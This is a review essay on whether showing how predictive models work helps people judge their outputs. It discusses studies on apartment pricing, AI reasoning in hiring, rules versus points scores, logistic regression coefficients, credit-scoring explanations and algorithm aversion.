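The researchers did not measure attention, either by tracking participants' eyes or by asking them afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had. If overload was the cause, people with the transparent model should have been less likely to remember the three bathrooms, which a single question at the end could have tested.

The warning is also an imperfect test of overload. It pointed out something odd and included a request to take it into account, which many people would reasonably read as a hint that the price was wrong. Such a hint could lower estimates even among people who had already noticed the bathrooms. The warning lowered estimates by \$50,000 to \$80,000 among people with the opaque model, who had no weights to distract them.

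Another possible cause is that participants find the calculation persuasive. A participant may notice the three bathrooms, see \$1,050,000 for bathrooms in the calculation, and accept the total because the calculation explains it. With an opaque model, participants see no calculation and have to decide whether \$1.5 million is reasonable. A warning would help here too, by giving people a reason to doubt a calculation they had accepted.

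A more recent experiment makes persuasion look plausible. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers using advice from a language model. Participants saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the second half of the task, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right answers. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so. For each candidate, participants decided, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

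Once participants had the extra rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw the short reasoning and 81.7% if they saw the long reasoning. The rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points among those who saw the short version and 15.0 points among those who saw the long one. People who read the reasoning therefore made less use of the rating, which the AI did not have.

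Overload doesn't explain this result well, because the short reasoning raised agreement about as much as the long reasoning did. Participants are also unlikely to have overlooked the extra rating, since the researchers had trained them to use it. Chen and colleagues conclude that showing reasoning on the screen persuades people to trust the AI too much. But unlike a table of weights, a language model's written reasoning presents an argument for a conclusion, which may make it more persuasive. The hiring experiment shows that a display can discourage people from using their own knowledge without overwhelming them, but it doesn't show that this happened with the apartments.

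The apartment results also rest on very few cases. Across four experiments and 3,800 people, the researchers used only three unusual apartments, two of them invented. All three had one bedroom and too many bathrooms, and the model priced them all too high. With so many participants, the differences on these apartments are unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiments provide little evidence about other kinds of mistake. Transparency might help, for instance, when a weight is plainly absurd, or when a model prices an apartment too low because it leaves out something a buyer would value. No other team appears to have repeated the experiments, with the same mistakes or with different ones.

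People can sometimes correct a faulty model while looking at detailed information about it. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance* (2026) gave 42 people plots explaining a model that the researchers had deliberately weakened. The participants' predictions had an average error of 99, compared with 121 for the model. They also correctly answered 33% of questions about where the model was weak, compared with 17% expected from guessing. But the reported results include no comparison with people who had no plots. Participants might have improved on such a weak model anyway, so we can't tell whether the plots helped them, hindered them or made no difference.

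### Warnings, first estimates and hidden weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues drew three ideas from their results for others to test: warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing them the model, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. They also noted that transparency had helped them as designers, because they could tell from the visible weight on bathrooms which apartments the model would overprice.

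A hospital or lender could produce warnings automatically by training a second model to recognise cases unlike those in the original data. In the fourth experiment, the researchers already knew which two apartments were unusual and put warnings only on those, so every warning was justified. A real detector would sometimes flag an unusual case that the model had predicted accurately, and a user who adjusted the prediction in response would make it worse. After enough false alarms, users might start to ignore even justified warnings.

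Such a detector would also miss mistakes on apartments that look ordinary. The two-feature model underpriced one of the ordinary test apartments by \$560,000, and nothing about its layout (three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet) would have triggered a warning. That mistake was slightly larger in dollars than the model's \$541,000 mistake on apartment 11, but much smaller as a share of the price (22% against 83%).

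In the third experiment, people estimated the price before seeing the model, and the harm from transparency disappeared. This gives some support for asking for an estimate first. Doing so did not seem to make people neglect the model on ordinary apartments either. Their final estimates differed from its predictions by \$123,000 to \$142,000 on average, compared with \$144,000 to \$164,000 in the first experiment. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and the researchers never randomly assigned people to estimate before or after seeing the model.

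Later evidence on this suggestion is mixed. In the hiring experiment, everyone made an independent decision before seeing the AI's advice, but showing the AI's reasoning still made them use their own knowledge less. Deciding first therefore did not prevent the problem, though it may have reduced it. Chen and colleagues could not test this because they had no group that skipped the first decision.

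In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants judged pairs of faces, and the researchers varied when the AI's advice appeared. In some versions it appeared only if the user asked for it, or only if it disagreed with the user's initial decision. Delaying the advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. When the advice is usually right, the harm from disregarding it can easily outweigh the benefit of reduced over-reliance.

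That experiment also comes closest to testing on-request displays, although its users could request the AI's advice, not its weights. Hiding the weights by default would remove the distraction that, under the overload explanation, keeps people from noticing errors. But users would then have to decide to look at the weights, and someone who hasn't noticed the three bathrooms has no obvious reason to ask how the model arrived at its price. If the real problem is persuasion, even a suspicious user who opens the calculation might be reassured by it.

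A display could instead list the features a model uses and leave out the weights. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested this with people who predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Their first experiment confirmed that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, even though they should depart from it mainly when they know something it leaves out. Averaging increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though the algorithm remained opaque. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked reduced error by 34%.

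These results are much more encouraging than those for apartment 12, perhaps because the tasks differed. The people predicting demand had relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and the list of features helped them see when to use it. The apartment participants could also see the number of bedrooms, which the two-feature model ignored, but they had to notice for themselves that it mattered.

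## The same decisions shown as rules, weights or points

In the apartment experiments, the transparent model was always a list of weights. A transparent model can also be a set of if-then rules, a decision tree, a table or a points score, and sometimes two of these forms give the same answer in every case. If people read one form much better than another, the disappointing results on apartment prices may be partly due to the list of weights rather than to transparency itself.

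### One decision, written twice

Suppose a hospital uses four yes-or-no facts to decide which discharged patients get a home visit. It could write the policy as a points score, with a visit for anyone who reaches 3 points:

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Earlier admission in the past year | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Over 75 | 1 |
| Takes more than ten medicines | 1 |

It could also write the policy as rules, with a visit for anyone who fits at least one line:

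- earlier admission and lives alone
- earlier admission and over 75
- earlier admission and more than ten medicines
- lives alone, over 75 and more than ten medicines

The four facts can combine in 16 ways, and the two versions give the same decision for each. Researchers call the second version an "or of ands" because a patient must meet every condition in at least one line.

With the score, a nurse who does every step takes eight steps for each patient, checking four facts, making three additions and comparing the total with 3. With the rules, the number of steps depends on the patient, because the nurse can stop at the first line that fits and abandon a line at the first condition that fails. A patient with an earlier admission who lives alone needs two checks. The slowest case, a patient with an earlier admission and none of the other three facts, needs seven.

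The score makes it easier to work out what would change the decision. A patient who lives alone and is over 75 has 2 points, so either of the other two facts would bring a visit. With the rules, the nurse has to look for lines with only one condition missing. People affected by a decision often care about what would change it. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check the calculation behind a client's risk score and argue about how far small changes in the facts would move it.

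Some policies suit only one form. Suppose the hospital visits patients who live alone and are over 75, and patients with an earlier admission and more than ten medicines, but no other patients with exactly two of these four facts. No points score can do this. Each chosen pair must reach the cut-off, so the four facts together must be worth at least twice the cut-off. But living alone plus an earlier admission must fall short, and so must being over 75 plus taking more than ten medicines, so the same four facts must be worth less than twice the cut-off. Other policies are short as scores but very long as rules. A score that gives one point for each of ten facts, with a cut-off of five, fits on a card, but the equivalent "or of ands" has 252 lines.

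### Length, new terms and the number of steps

No single form did best in all the early comparisons. Narayanan and colleagues cite work by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) on credit scoring, in which people preferred decision tables to other forms and used them more accurately. A decision table is a grid that gives the decision for each combination of facts. They also cite a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues, in which people working with games preferred trees to tables.

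In their own experiments, Narayanan and colleagues used only rules and varied their content. Participants read a set of rules about an imaginary alien's tastes in food or its medical treatment, then judged whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. Because the aliens were imaginary, participants could not rely on knowledge of real food or medicine. The rule sets had two, six or ten lines in one part of the study and introduced between one and five new concepts in another. For instance, one rule might define an alien as "sad" on rainy weekends, and a later rule would specify what a sad alien should eat.

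Almost every addition slowed people down, but extra lines and extra concepts slowed them down much more than repeated conditions did. Participants also seemed to prefer one long line to several short ones that each defined a term used in the next. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a named concept to save time.

The hospital could shorten its rules in the same way. If "frail" means living alone, being over 75 or taking more than ten medicines, the first three lines become "earlier admission and frail". This is shorter, but the reader now has to look up a definition. A nurse would probably find "frail" easier than an arbitrary fact about an alien, but she may apply her own idea of frailty instead of the hospital's.

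Slack and colleagues summarise six related experiments, with 900 participants in all, in which more complex rule sets took longer to use but complexity had no significant connection with accuracy. Participants apparently took the extra time they needed, which people might not have on a busy ward.

Slack and colleagues compared different kinds of model by counting the operations a computer performs when it runs each one on a case. In a decision tree, each branch takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended and making a comparison. Reaching the end takes two more. In their example, one case passes five branches and needs 17 operations, while another case in the same tree passes ten and needs 32. A model's size is therefore only a rough guide to how many operations a particular case needs.

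They then asked 1,000 people to run decision trees, logistic regressions (which add up weighted features and turn the total into a probability) and small neural networks. The data were artificial and the features had letters for names, so participants could rely only on the calculation. After each case, they answered a "what if" question about the same case with one number slightly changed. They could see their earlier working but had no blank worksheet for redoing it.

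As the number of operations rose, people took longer and got fewer of these combined tasks right. The results supported the usual view that people can work through trees and logistic regressions, and that they do worse with neural networks. They could not work through the largest networks. This fits the apartment experiments, where seeing the weights helped people guess the output of a two-feature model but not an eight-feature one.

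The layout probably made the logistic regression harder than it needed to be. Participants multiplied each feature by its weight, added up the results and a constant, and then put the total into this formula, which the researchers suggested typing into a search engine:

output = 1 ÷ (1 + 2.7^(−total))

They answered "yes" if the output was at least 0.5. That happens exactly when the total is zero or more, so they could have skipped the formula and checked whether the total was negative. Any comparison between weights and trees depends partly on the particular layouts used to show them.

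### Wine, mushrooms and a neural network

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared rules and weights on two tasks. In the first, ordinary simulation, people predicted an AI system's output for a given case. In the second, counterfactual simulation, they moved a slider to change one feature of a case just enough to switch the AI's output. This is a harder version of the "what if" question because people have to find the change as well as its effect.

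The AI system was a neural network that used six features to classify wines as high or low quality, or mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The rules came from a decision tree and the weights from a linear formula, both of which imitated the network, so they were post-hoc explanations of an opaque model. The researchers chose cases so that each imitation matched the network on 90% of them, which meant that someone who followed the explanation perfectly would score about 90% on the first task.

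The 340 participants saw rules, weights or a hybrid in which the form varied at random from trial to trial. Each participant did 40 trials of each task, some with the explanation and some without it. The paper reports 27,600 trials, although 340 people doing 80 trials each would produce 27,200. In the prediction task, participants saw the network's answer after each trial, so they could also learn from experience.

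Rules helped most while people could see them. With the tree on the screen, participants predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. Without it, they were right 63.9% of the time for both, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference in the weights and hybrid groups.

The table gives the comparisons in which rules and weights differed significantly.

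| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Predict the output for mushrooms, explanation on screen | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Switch the output for wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

So neither form was better overall. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules did well on mushrooms because the features there were related to the output in less straightforward ways, which a sum of weights captures poorly, and because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree.

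They also conclude that people can absorb weights more easily than rules, since the weights group did just as well after the weights were removed. The wine result supports this. The mushroom result is less convincing, because people who could see the weights got only 65.6% right, little better than people who were trying to remember a tree. If the weights hardly helped when visible, removing them would make little difference whether or not people had absorbed them. The experiment also had no group that learned only from the network's answers, so we can't tell how much of the 72.3% on wine came from the weights and how much from practice.

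The low scores for switching the output need even more careful interpretation, because a participant succeeded only if the neural network changed its answer, and the network did not always change where the rules implied it would. Suppose the tree puts the dividing line at 11% alcohol. A participant who moves a wine from 10.9% to 11.1% has read the tree correctly and kept the change as small as possible, as instructed, but the network may not switch until 12%. Participants shown rules did make smaller changes than the others. Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries in the explanations differed substantially from the network's.

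A transparent model doesn't have this problem, because the rules are the model. The 26.8% is therefore a reason for caution about using rules to explain another model, but it is poor evidence of how well people can find changes in a rule set that makes the decisions itself.

Model size made no significant difference here, but the researchers tested only trees with two or three levels and formulas with three or six weights. They also excluded about 300 people who failed a comprehension test, nearly half of those who took it, so the results describe only people who had shown they could read the display. Hospitals and banks can't always screen their staff this way, and they can't screen the people their decisions affect.

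### How people read weights and trees

Before the main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked. Some students given weights did rough arithmetic, multiplying the features that seemed to matter most by their weights, adding the results and checking whether the total was positive or negative. Others remembered only whether each weight was positive or negative, so they judged that a wine high in alcohol and low in vinegar taint was probably one type and not the other. Students given a tree started at the top and compared one feature at a time with its threshold. When working from memory, they sometimes confused the thresholds or forgot which feature came next.

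To switch an output, the more careful students worked backwards from the weights. One had a total of about 290 and a weight of 90 on the mushroom's height. Dividing 290 by 90 gives a little over 3, so the student decided to reduce the height by 4, enough to make the total negative. Others changed a feature they remembered as important until the answer felt different. With a tree, students changed a feature enough to cross the threshold at the top or bottom of the path. In both groups, some students repeated the change they had made last time.

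The researchers built these seven strategies into CoXAM, a computer simulation of a person reading an explanation. The simulated reader remembers recent and often-used items best, and chooses strategies by weighing accuracy against time. When it adds up weights, the strength of its evidence depends on how far the features agree:

evidence = |sum of contributions| ÷ sum of the contributions' sizes

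If two features contribute +5 and +4, the evidence is 9 ÷ 9, or 1, and the answer is easy. If they contribute +5 and −4, the evidence is 1 ÷ 9, or about 0.11, and the simulated reader is slower and more likely to choose wrongly. One student likewise reported that totals close to zero were hard to judge.

In the simulation, remembering directions gave the right answer for 73.3% of wines, while rough arithmetic was right for 48.1%, no better than guessing. For mushrooms, arithmetic was more accurate, at 62.7% against 52.8%. Rawshan and colleagues explain that the wine numbers were harder to work with mentally because of their size. When the simulated reader had both rules and weights, it usually followed the tree, even for wine, where remembering directions was slightly more accurate. Following the tree took 9.1 seconds, compared with 11.1 for remembering directions. In the switching task,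 the simulation's estimate was that the rules group repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials, and this was the least accurate strategy.

These figures describe simulated people. Participants in the main experiment did not report their strategies, and the researchers tuned CoXAM to the same answers it then reproduced. Its close match with the average prediction scores (a correlation of 0.91) is therefore weaker evidence than a successful forecast for new people would be. For the group that used rules on the mushroom task, a much simpler account, in which people follow the tree and occasionally make mistakes, did slightly better than CoXAM on a measure that penalises complexity.

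Still, the think-aloud sessions show directly that two people can use the same weights quite differently. The researchers suggest teaching users the strategy that works best for the task. Another option is to turn the formula into a points score, which makes the arithmetic easier.

### When an easy score is too convincing

People may follow a points score too readily because it is so easy to use. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as an "or of ands" rule or as a score. The two displays were logically equivalent, like the two versions of the home-visit policy. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it.

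The researchers then gave the score non-integer weights, which made it look more complex, and people behaved much as they had with the rules. Such a change need not affect any decision. If the hospital multiplied all its points by 1.3, an earlier admission would be worth 2.6 points, each of the other facts would be worth 1.3, and the cut-off would be 3.9. The same patients would get a visit, but fewer nurses would add up the points in their heads.

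*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) also compared a transparent model with an opaque one. It is probably another account of the same study, since the programme for *Interpretable AI*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists the three researchers together only once. They worked out how far a rational person would follow the model, given participants' prior beliefs and the available information, and counted only reliance beyond that as over-reliance.

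By this standard, transparent models could lead to over-reliance, and the amount of over-reliance varied between models that seemed equally interpretable. Skirzynski and colleagues conclude that transparency is not enough to produce appropriate reliance and is, at present, counterproductive. Their abstracts give the direction of these effects but not their size, so the work is better evidence that the form of a display matters than that any hospital should avoid points scores.

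The result for non-integer weights helps with a question the apartment experiments left open, which is why people with a transparent model were worse at correcting its errors. If the cause was overload, people should follow a bad prediction more closely when the display is more complicated. But people relied less on the model when non-integer weights made the display more complicated. That is easier to explain if people find a simple calculation more persuasive than a messy one. Or awkward numbers may make people give up on the sum and think about the case for themselves.

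Neither explanation justifies adding decimals on purpose. Decimals would make the score harder to check, and users who rely less on the model do worse when it is right and they are wrong.

### Predicting an algorithm without seeing its calculation

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often don't need to see a calculation to predict its result, whereas the comparisons above are all based on the assumption that they do. Most people could guess whether a large language model will classify a post as political by asking themselves whether the post is political, although nobody could follow the billions of numbers involved.

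Their theory is that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. An available algorithm uses a concept people recognise and can bring to mind. A compact algorithm's behaviour amounts to one coherent idea instead of several unrelated ones. An aligned algorithm applies the concept to particular cases as the person would.

A preregistered experiment tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one algorithm, with no description of how it worked, and then predicted which post in each pair of new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People did best with algorithms that met all three criteria, including complex ones built on language models. When an algorithm failed even one criterion, their accuracy was close to chance, even for some very simple algorithms that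 only counted words.

The criteria also help explain some of the trouble people have with transparent models. The eight-feature apartment formula is not compact, and its odd weight on rooms also makes it poorly aligned. The hospital's rule about frail patients is compact, but it counts medicines, so a nurse who thinks of frailty as unsteadiness and weight loss will mispredict its results.

But Popowski and colleagues' participants had to infer each algorithm from its rankings, so the experiment doesn't show that displaying a simple calculation is pointless. An algorithm that counts certain words is hard to guess from a feed, but anyone who has the list of words can easily predict what it will do. Slack and colleagues' participants could run decision trees and logistic regressions by following the steps, even though the features were called "a" and "b" and brought no familiar concept to mind.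 Whether that contradicts the "if and only if" depends on what counts as a mental model of an algorithm. Following the steps may not count, but it is enough for a lawyer who wants to check a client's score.

Alignment also makes it harder for users to catch a model's mistakes. People who predict a model by asking what they would decide themselves do best when its decisions match their own, including the wrong ones. If a nurse and a model both overlook a sick patient because he looks well, she will predict the model's output correctly and have no reason to override it.

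## Finance practitioners reading logistic regression coefficients

In the apartment model, a bathroom added \$350,000 to the predicted price of any apartment. Lenders and hospitals often need a probability instead, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and logistic regression is a common model for this. People usually count it as transparent because the whole model is a short list of weights, called coefficients. But how much a coefficient changes a person's probability depends on what that probability was to begin with.

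### From a weighted sum to a probability

Logistic regression begins with the same weighted sum as a linear model. The total can be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the model then puts the total through an S-shaped curve:

total = constant + coefficient₁ × feature₁ + coefficient₂ × feature₂ + …

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Here e is a fixed number, about 2.718. Increasing the total from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, but increasing it from 2 to 4 raises the probability only to 0.98, because the curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends.

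A coefficient does have a constant effect on the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. In logistic regression the odds equal e^total, and adding to an exponent multiplies the result:

e^(total + coefficient) = e^total × e^coefficient

So raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by e^coefficient, whatever they were before.

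### Alice and Bob

Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), at the bank JPMorgan, illustrate the difficulty in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. A model gives Alice a risk of 0.10 and Bob 0.25, and it counts 0.5 or more as high. Both learn that one feature has a coefficient of 1.61 and want to know what would happen if that feature went up by one unit. Their odds would be about five times as high, since e^1.61 is about 5.

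| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Odds before | 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111 | 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.333 |
| Odds after multiplying by 5 | 0.556 | 1.667 |
| Risk after, odds ÷ (1 + odds) | 0.357 | 0.625 |
| Change in risk | +0.257 | +0.375 |

Alice stays in the low-risk group and Bob moves into the high-risk one, although both received the same coefficient.

Multiplying the odds by 5 multiplies the risk by less than 5. Alice's risk becomes about 3.6 times as high and Bob's 2.5 times. A risk of 0.01 would rise to 0.048, nearly five times as high but an increase of less than four percentage points.

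The curve explains why the two changes differ in size, but only Bob crosses the threshold because he started closer to it. A straight-line model could separate them too. To find out which group they would end up in, Alice and Bob could check whether the new total was negative, without using the curve. Adding 1.61 raises Alice's total from −2.20 to −0.59 and Bob's from −1.10 to 0.51, so only Bob ends up above zero.

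### A survey of AI staff at a bank

Dervovic and colleagues sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm. Forty-six responded, and the analysis covered the 36 who completed the training examples and answered more than 35% of the test scenarios.

Each scenario showed two models side by side, each with a constant and two features. Model B was a logistic regression. Model A was a "linearised" version of it, which replaces the curve with a straight line and gives similar risks. The researchers did not tell participants what kind of models these were, or that Model A came from Model B.

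After three training examples, participants worked through six scenarios. They saw both sets of coefficients, a case and both models' outputs for it. Then one feature changed, and they had to say whether each output would go up or down and choose the approximate size of the change from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know".

The full version of *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* includes the questions. In one, the first feature rises by 3.455. Its coefficient in the linearised model is 0.058, and multiplying the two numbers gives the rise in output, 0.20. In the logistic model, the coefficient is 0.301 and the output starts at 0.088. Calculating the change along the logistic curve gives a rise of about 0.13. A later question uses the same models and the same change in the feature, but the logistic output starts at 0.686. The linearised output again rises by 0.20, and the logistic output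 rises by about 0.17.

Participants could usually tell the direction of the change with either model, since the sign of the coefficient shows it. The linearised model had a small advantage, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 16 percentage points.

The practitioners seldom got the size of the change right with logistic regression. "Don't know" was the most common response, followed by wrong answers. With the linearised model, most responses were correct, an advantage of 23 to 50 points over logistic regression. In the apartment experiments, laypeople who saw the weights of a two-feature model guessed its output better than people who didn't. The models shown to the practitioners also had two features, and the practitioners worked in AI, so having few features does not guarantee that people can predict a model's output.

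Most participants said neither model was easier to reason about, while 13 chose the linearised model and one chose logistic regression. People's ratings are again a poor guide to their performance, this time because they underrated a display that had helped them. Dervovic and colleagues suggest that anyone who gives out coefficients should also give readers a way to check that they have understood them.

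### Replacing the curve with a straight line

Dervovic and colleagues call their alternative a linearised additive model. It keeps the total from a logistic regression that someone has already fitted, and changes only the last step:

risk = 0.5 + total ÷ 5.2, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

The 5.2 is the same for every model. It comes from fitting a sloping line, with flat ends at 0 and 1, to the curve by least squares. The line stays within about 7 percentage points of the curve, and both equal 0.5 when the total is 0, so using the line instead of the curve never changes a decision with a threshold of 0.5.

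In the linearised model, dividing a coefficient by 5.2 gives its effect on the risk. For Alice and Bob, this effect is 1.61 ÷ 5.2, or 0.31. Dervovic and colleagues add it to the original risks and get 0.41 for Alice and 0.56 for Bob. Strictly, the linearised model also changes the starting risks to 0.08 and 0.29, so the final risks are 0.39 and 0.60. Either way, Alice stays low-risk and Bob becomes high-risk.

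The simple reading works only on the sloping part of the line. AIhub's *Building trust in AI* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, uses made-up data to predict whether a house will sell for more than \$300,000. The linearised probability is 0 for houses below 1,500 square feet and 1 for houses above 2,000. In between, each square foot adds 0.002, so going from 1,600 to 1,700 square feet adds 0.2. Going from 1,200 to 1,300 adds nothing, although a reader who had only the coefficient would expect the same 0.2 increase. An earlier paper on the method, *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022), warns that coefficients need careful reading once the output has reached 0 or 1.

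Those flat ends begin where the original logistic model gives a risk of about 7% or 93%. The linearised model gives everyone outside that range a risk of 0 or 1, so people with risks of 5% and 0.05% both get 0. Developers can stop the line just short of 0 and 1, but everyone at the same end would still get the same number. They can also make the line less steep, which covers more people but fits the curve less well.

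### The cost in accuracy

The researchers compared the original and linearised models on 24 loan and bankruptcy datasets. They measured ranking accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who defaults than to a random person who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Linearising did not measurably reduce accuracy for plain logistic regression, and reduced it by about 0.003 for two more elaborate additive models. A small loss is expected, because straightening the curve in a simple additive model leaves people in the same order, apart from ties among those whose predicted risk is rounded to 0 or 1.

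The result for plain logistic regression is weaker than it looks. Of the 24 datasets, 13 are slices of one large file from the lender Lending Club. On 12 of those slices, the plain model scored between 0.50 and 0.56 before linearisation, so it was ranking people almost at random and had little accuracy to lose. The German, Australian, Japanese and American home-equity data are more informative because the plain model scored between 0.76 and 0.93 on them, and linearising it still lowered its score by no more than about 0.003.

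Linearising also worsened calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk go on to default. Linearising increased the average mismatch by about half a percentage point and the worst mismatch by about three points. But the original models were already far off on much of the data, by 14 to 24 points on average for the Australian, Polish and Taiwanese sets, so we can't tell much from this comparison about how linearising would harm a model that starts out well calibrated.

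The share of people rounded to certainty varies widely by dataset. With the simpler of the two elaborate models, it was about 5% in the home-equity data, 19% in the German data and 81% to 94% in the Lending Club slices. The Lending Club figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the features included money recovered after a default. That information justifies near-certain predictions, but a lender can't know it when deciding on a loan.

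### Weaknesses of the survey

The researchers tested their own method on 36 volunteers, all colleagues from one firm. More than half of the people they invited did not respond. The six scenarios used only two pairs of models, so the large advantage could depend partly on the numbers in those models.

Some details of the design favoured the linearised model. It always came first, so participants may have had less patience left for the logistic model. The answer options also suited it better. In all three scenarios with the first pair of models, the linearised output changed by 0.20, which was one of the options. The logistic output changed by about 0.13 or 0.17, which fell between options and may have led more people to answer "don't know".

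Participants also had little reason to do the full calculation. The instructions suggested that they rely on intuition and not spend too long computing, although they could use a calculator. Nobody had told them that Model B was a logistic regression, so even people who knew the formula had to guess that it applied. Dervovic and colleagues conclude that skilled participants can't reliably reproduce the behaviour of small logistic models from their coefficients. The survey supports a narrower conclusion, that skilled people who read unlabelled coefficients quickly do not see how much the output will change. That is still a problem for disclosure, because a loan applicant is likely to know less about the formula than the participants did.

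The survey tested how well practitioners could simulate the model, but they did not have to approve a loan or judge whether a predicted risk was wrong. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at guessing the model's output were also the least likely to correct its worst mistake, so linearised coefficients may not lead to better lending.

### Giving coefficients to applicants and clinicians

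A lender who publishes "coefficient: 1.61" shows applicants whether a feature raises or lowers their risk, but few will be able to work out by how much. The lender can do that calculation for them without changing the model, for example by telling Alice that her risk would go from 10% to 36%. If only the decision matters, the lender could give each applicant their total, the cut-off and the coefficients, and applicants would need only simple addition to work it out.

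European law supports a similar conclusion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, and said it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. New EU rules on consumer credit also give people the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, according to a summary on Mondaq. Member states have had to apply these rules since 20 November 2026, the date Regulation Tomorrow (2023) gave when the directive was published.

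SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, describes its new score as the sum of points for twelve criteria, which people can add up without understanding odds. The score ranges from 100 to 999, and consumers see the same score as companies do. PwC Legal reports that the twelve criteria replaced about 250 data points, and that a person with no payment problems gets 264 points for that alone.

Even so, some people have found the score hard to understand. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations, describes complaints from March to May 2026. Some people could not tell which factors had lowered their score or how to raise it. Others knew the reason but found it absurd, such as losing points for switching to a cheaper provider, and one asked what their home had to do with their finances. The federation selected striking cases, so they can't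 show how common these problems are, and many of them arose when the agency changed systems. But they suggest that applicants can follow easy arithmetic and still not know why a criterion counts at all or whether a particular score will get them the loan.

For clinicians, the rounding in a linearised model may matter more than its readability. Many serious complications are rare, and a doctor may treat a patient with a 5% risk differently from one with a 1% risk. The linearised model would give both patients a risk of zero. It would be safer to keep the logistic model and show the patient's risk before and after a change in a feature, as a lender could for Alice.

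But that figure describes the model's output, and changing the feature may do nothing for the patient. *Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models* points out that linear and additive models can give weight to features that carry no information about the outcome on their own. Suppose a blood-pressure monitor reads too high in cold rooms. Room temperature doesn't affect the patient's health, but a model can use it to correct the reading, so temperature gets a nonzero coefficient. For any given reading, the predicted risk is then higher in a warm room, and a clinician who does the arithmetic correctly could still conclude that warm rooms are dangerous.

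## Choosing and adjusting a bike-rental forecast

The bank staff in the logistic regression survey had to work out what a model would predict, but not decide whether to use it. When people have that choice, they often turn down a model that would outperform them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reluctance in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their experiments, most people chose an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. People who had watched it make mistakes were much more likely to prefer a human forecaster, even if they had seen the algorithm do better than the human.

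The same researchers later found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its forecasts slightly. Transparency might reassure people in a similar way. An experiment on bike rentals tested both ideas together.

### Adjusting a forecast by two points

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a maths test. They could use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

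A second study, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with 5 and 68% with 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't do much about an average error of 17.5, so people probably chose the model for some reason other than expecting to fix its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the forecast but care little about the amount.

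The benefit came mostly from getting people to use the model, since their adjustments did little to improve accuracy. In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. People who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used it unchanged (18.2). Those who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5.

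In a further experiment, permission to adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles made people more likely to choose them, whether they came from an algorithm or another person. The share who chose the algorithm rose from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the other person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41%. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, partly confirmed the benefit of adjusting forecasts but reported difficulties in reproducing the earlier results. They also found that letting people choose the algorithm that trained the model reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not.

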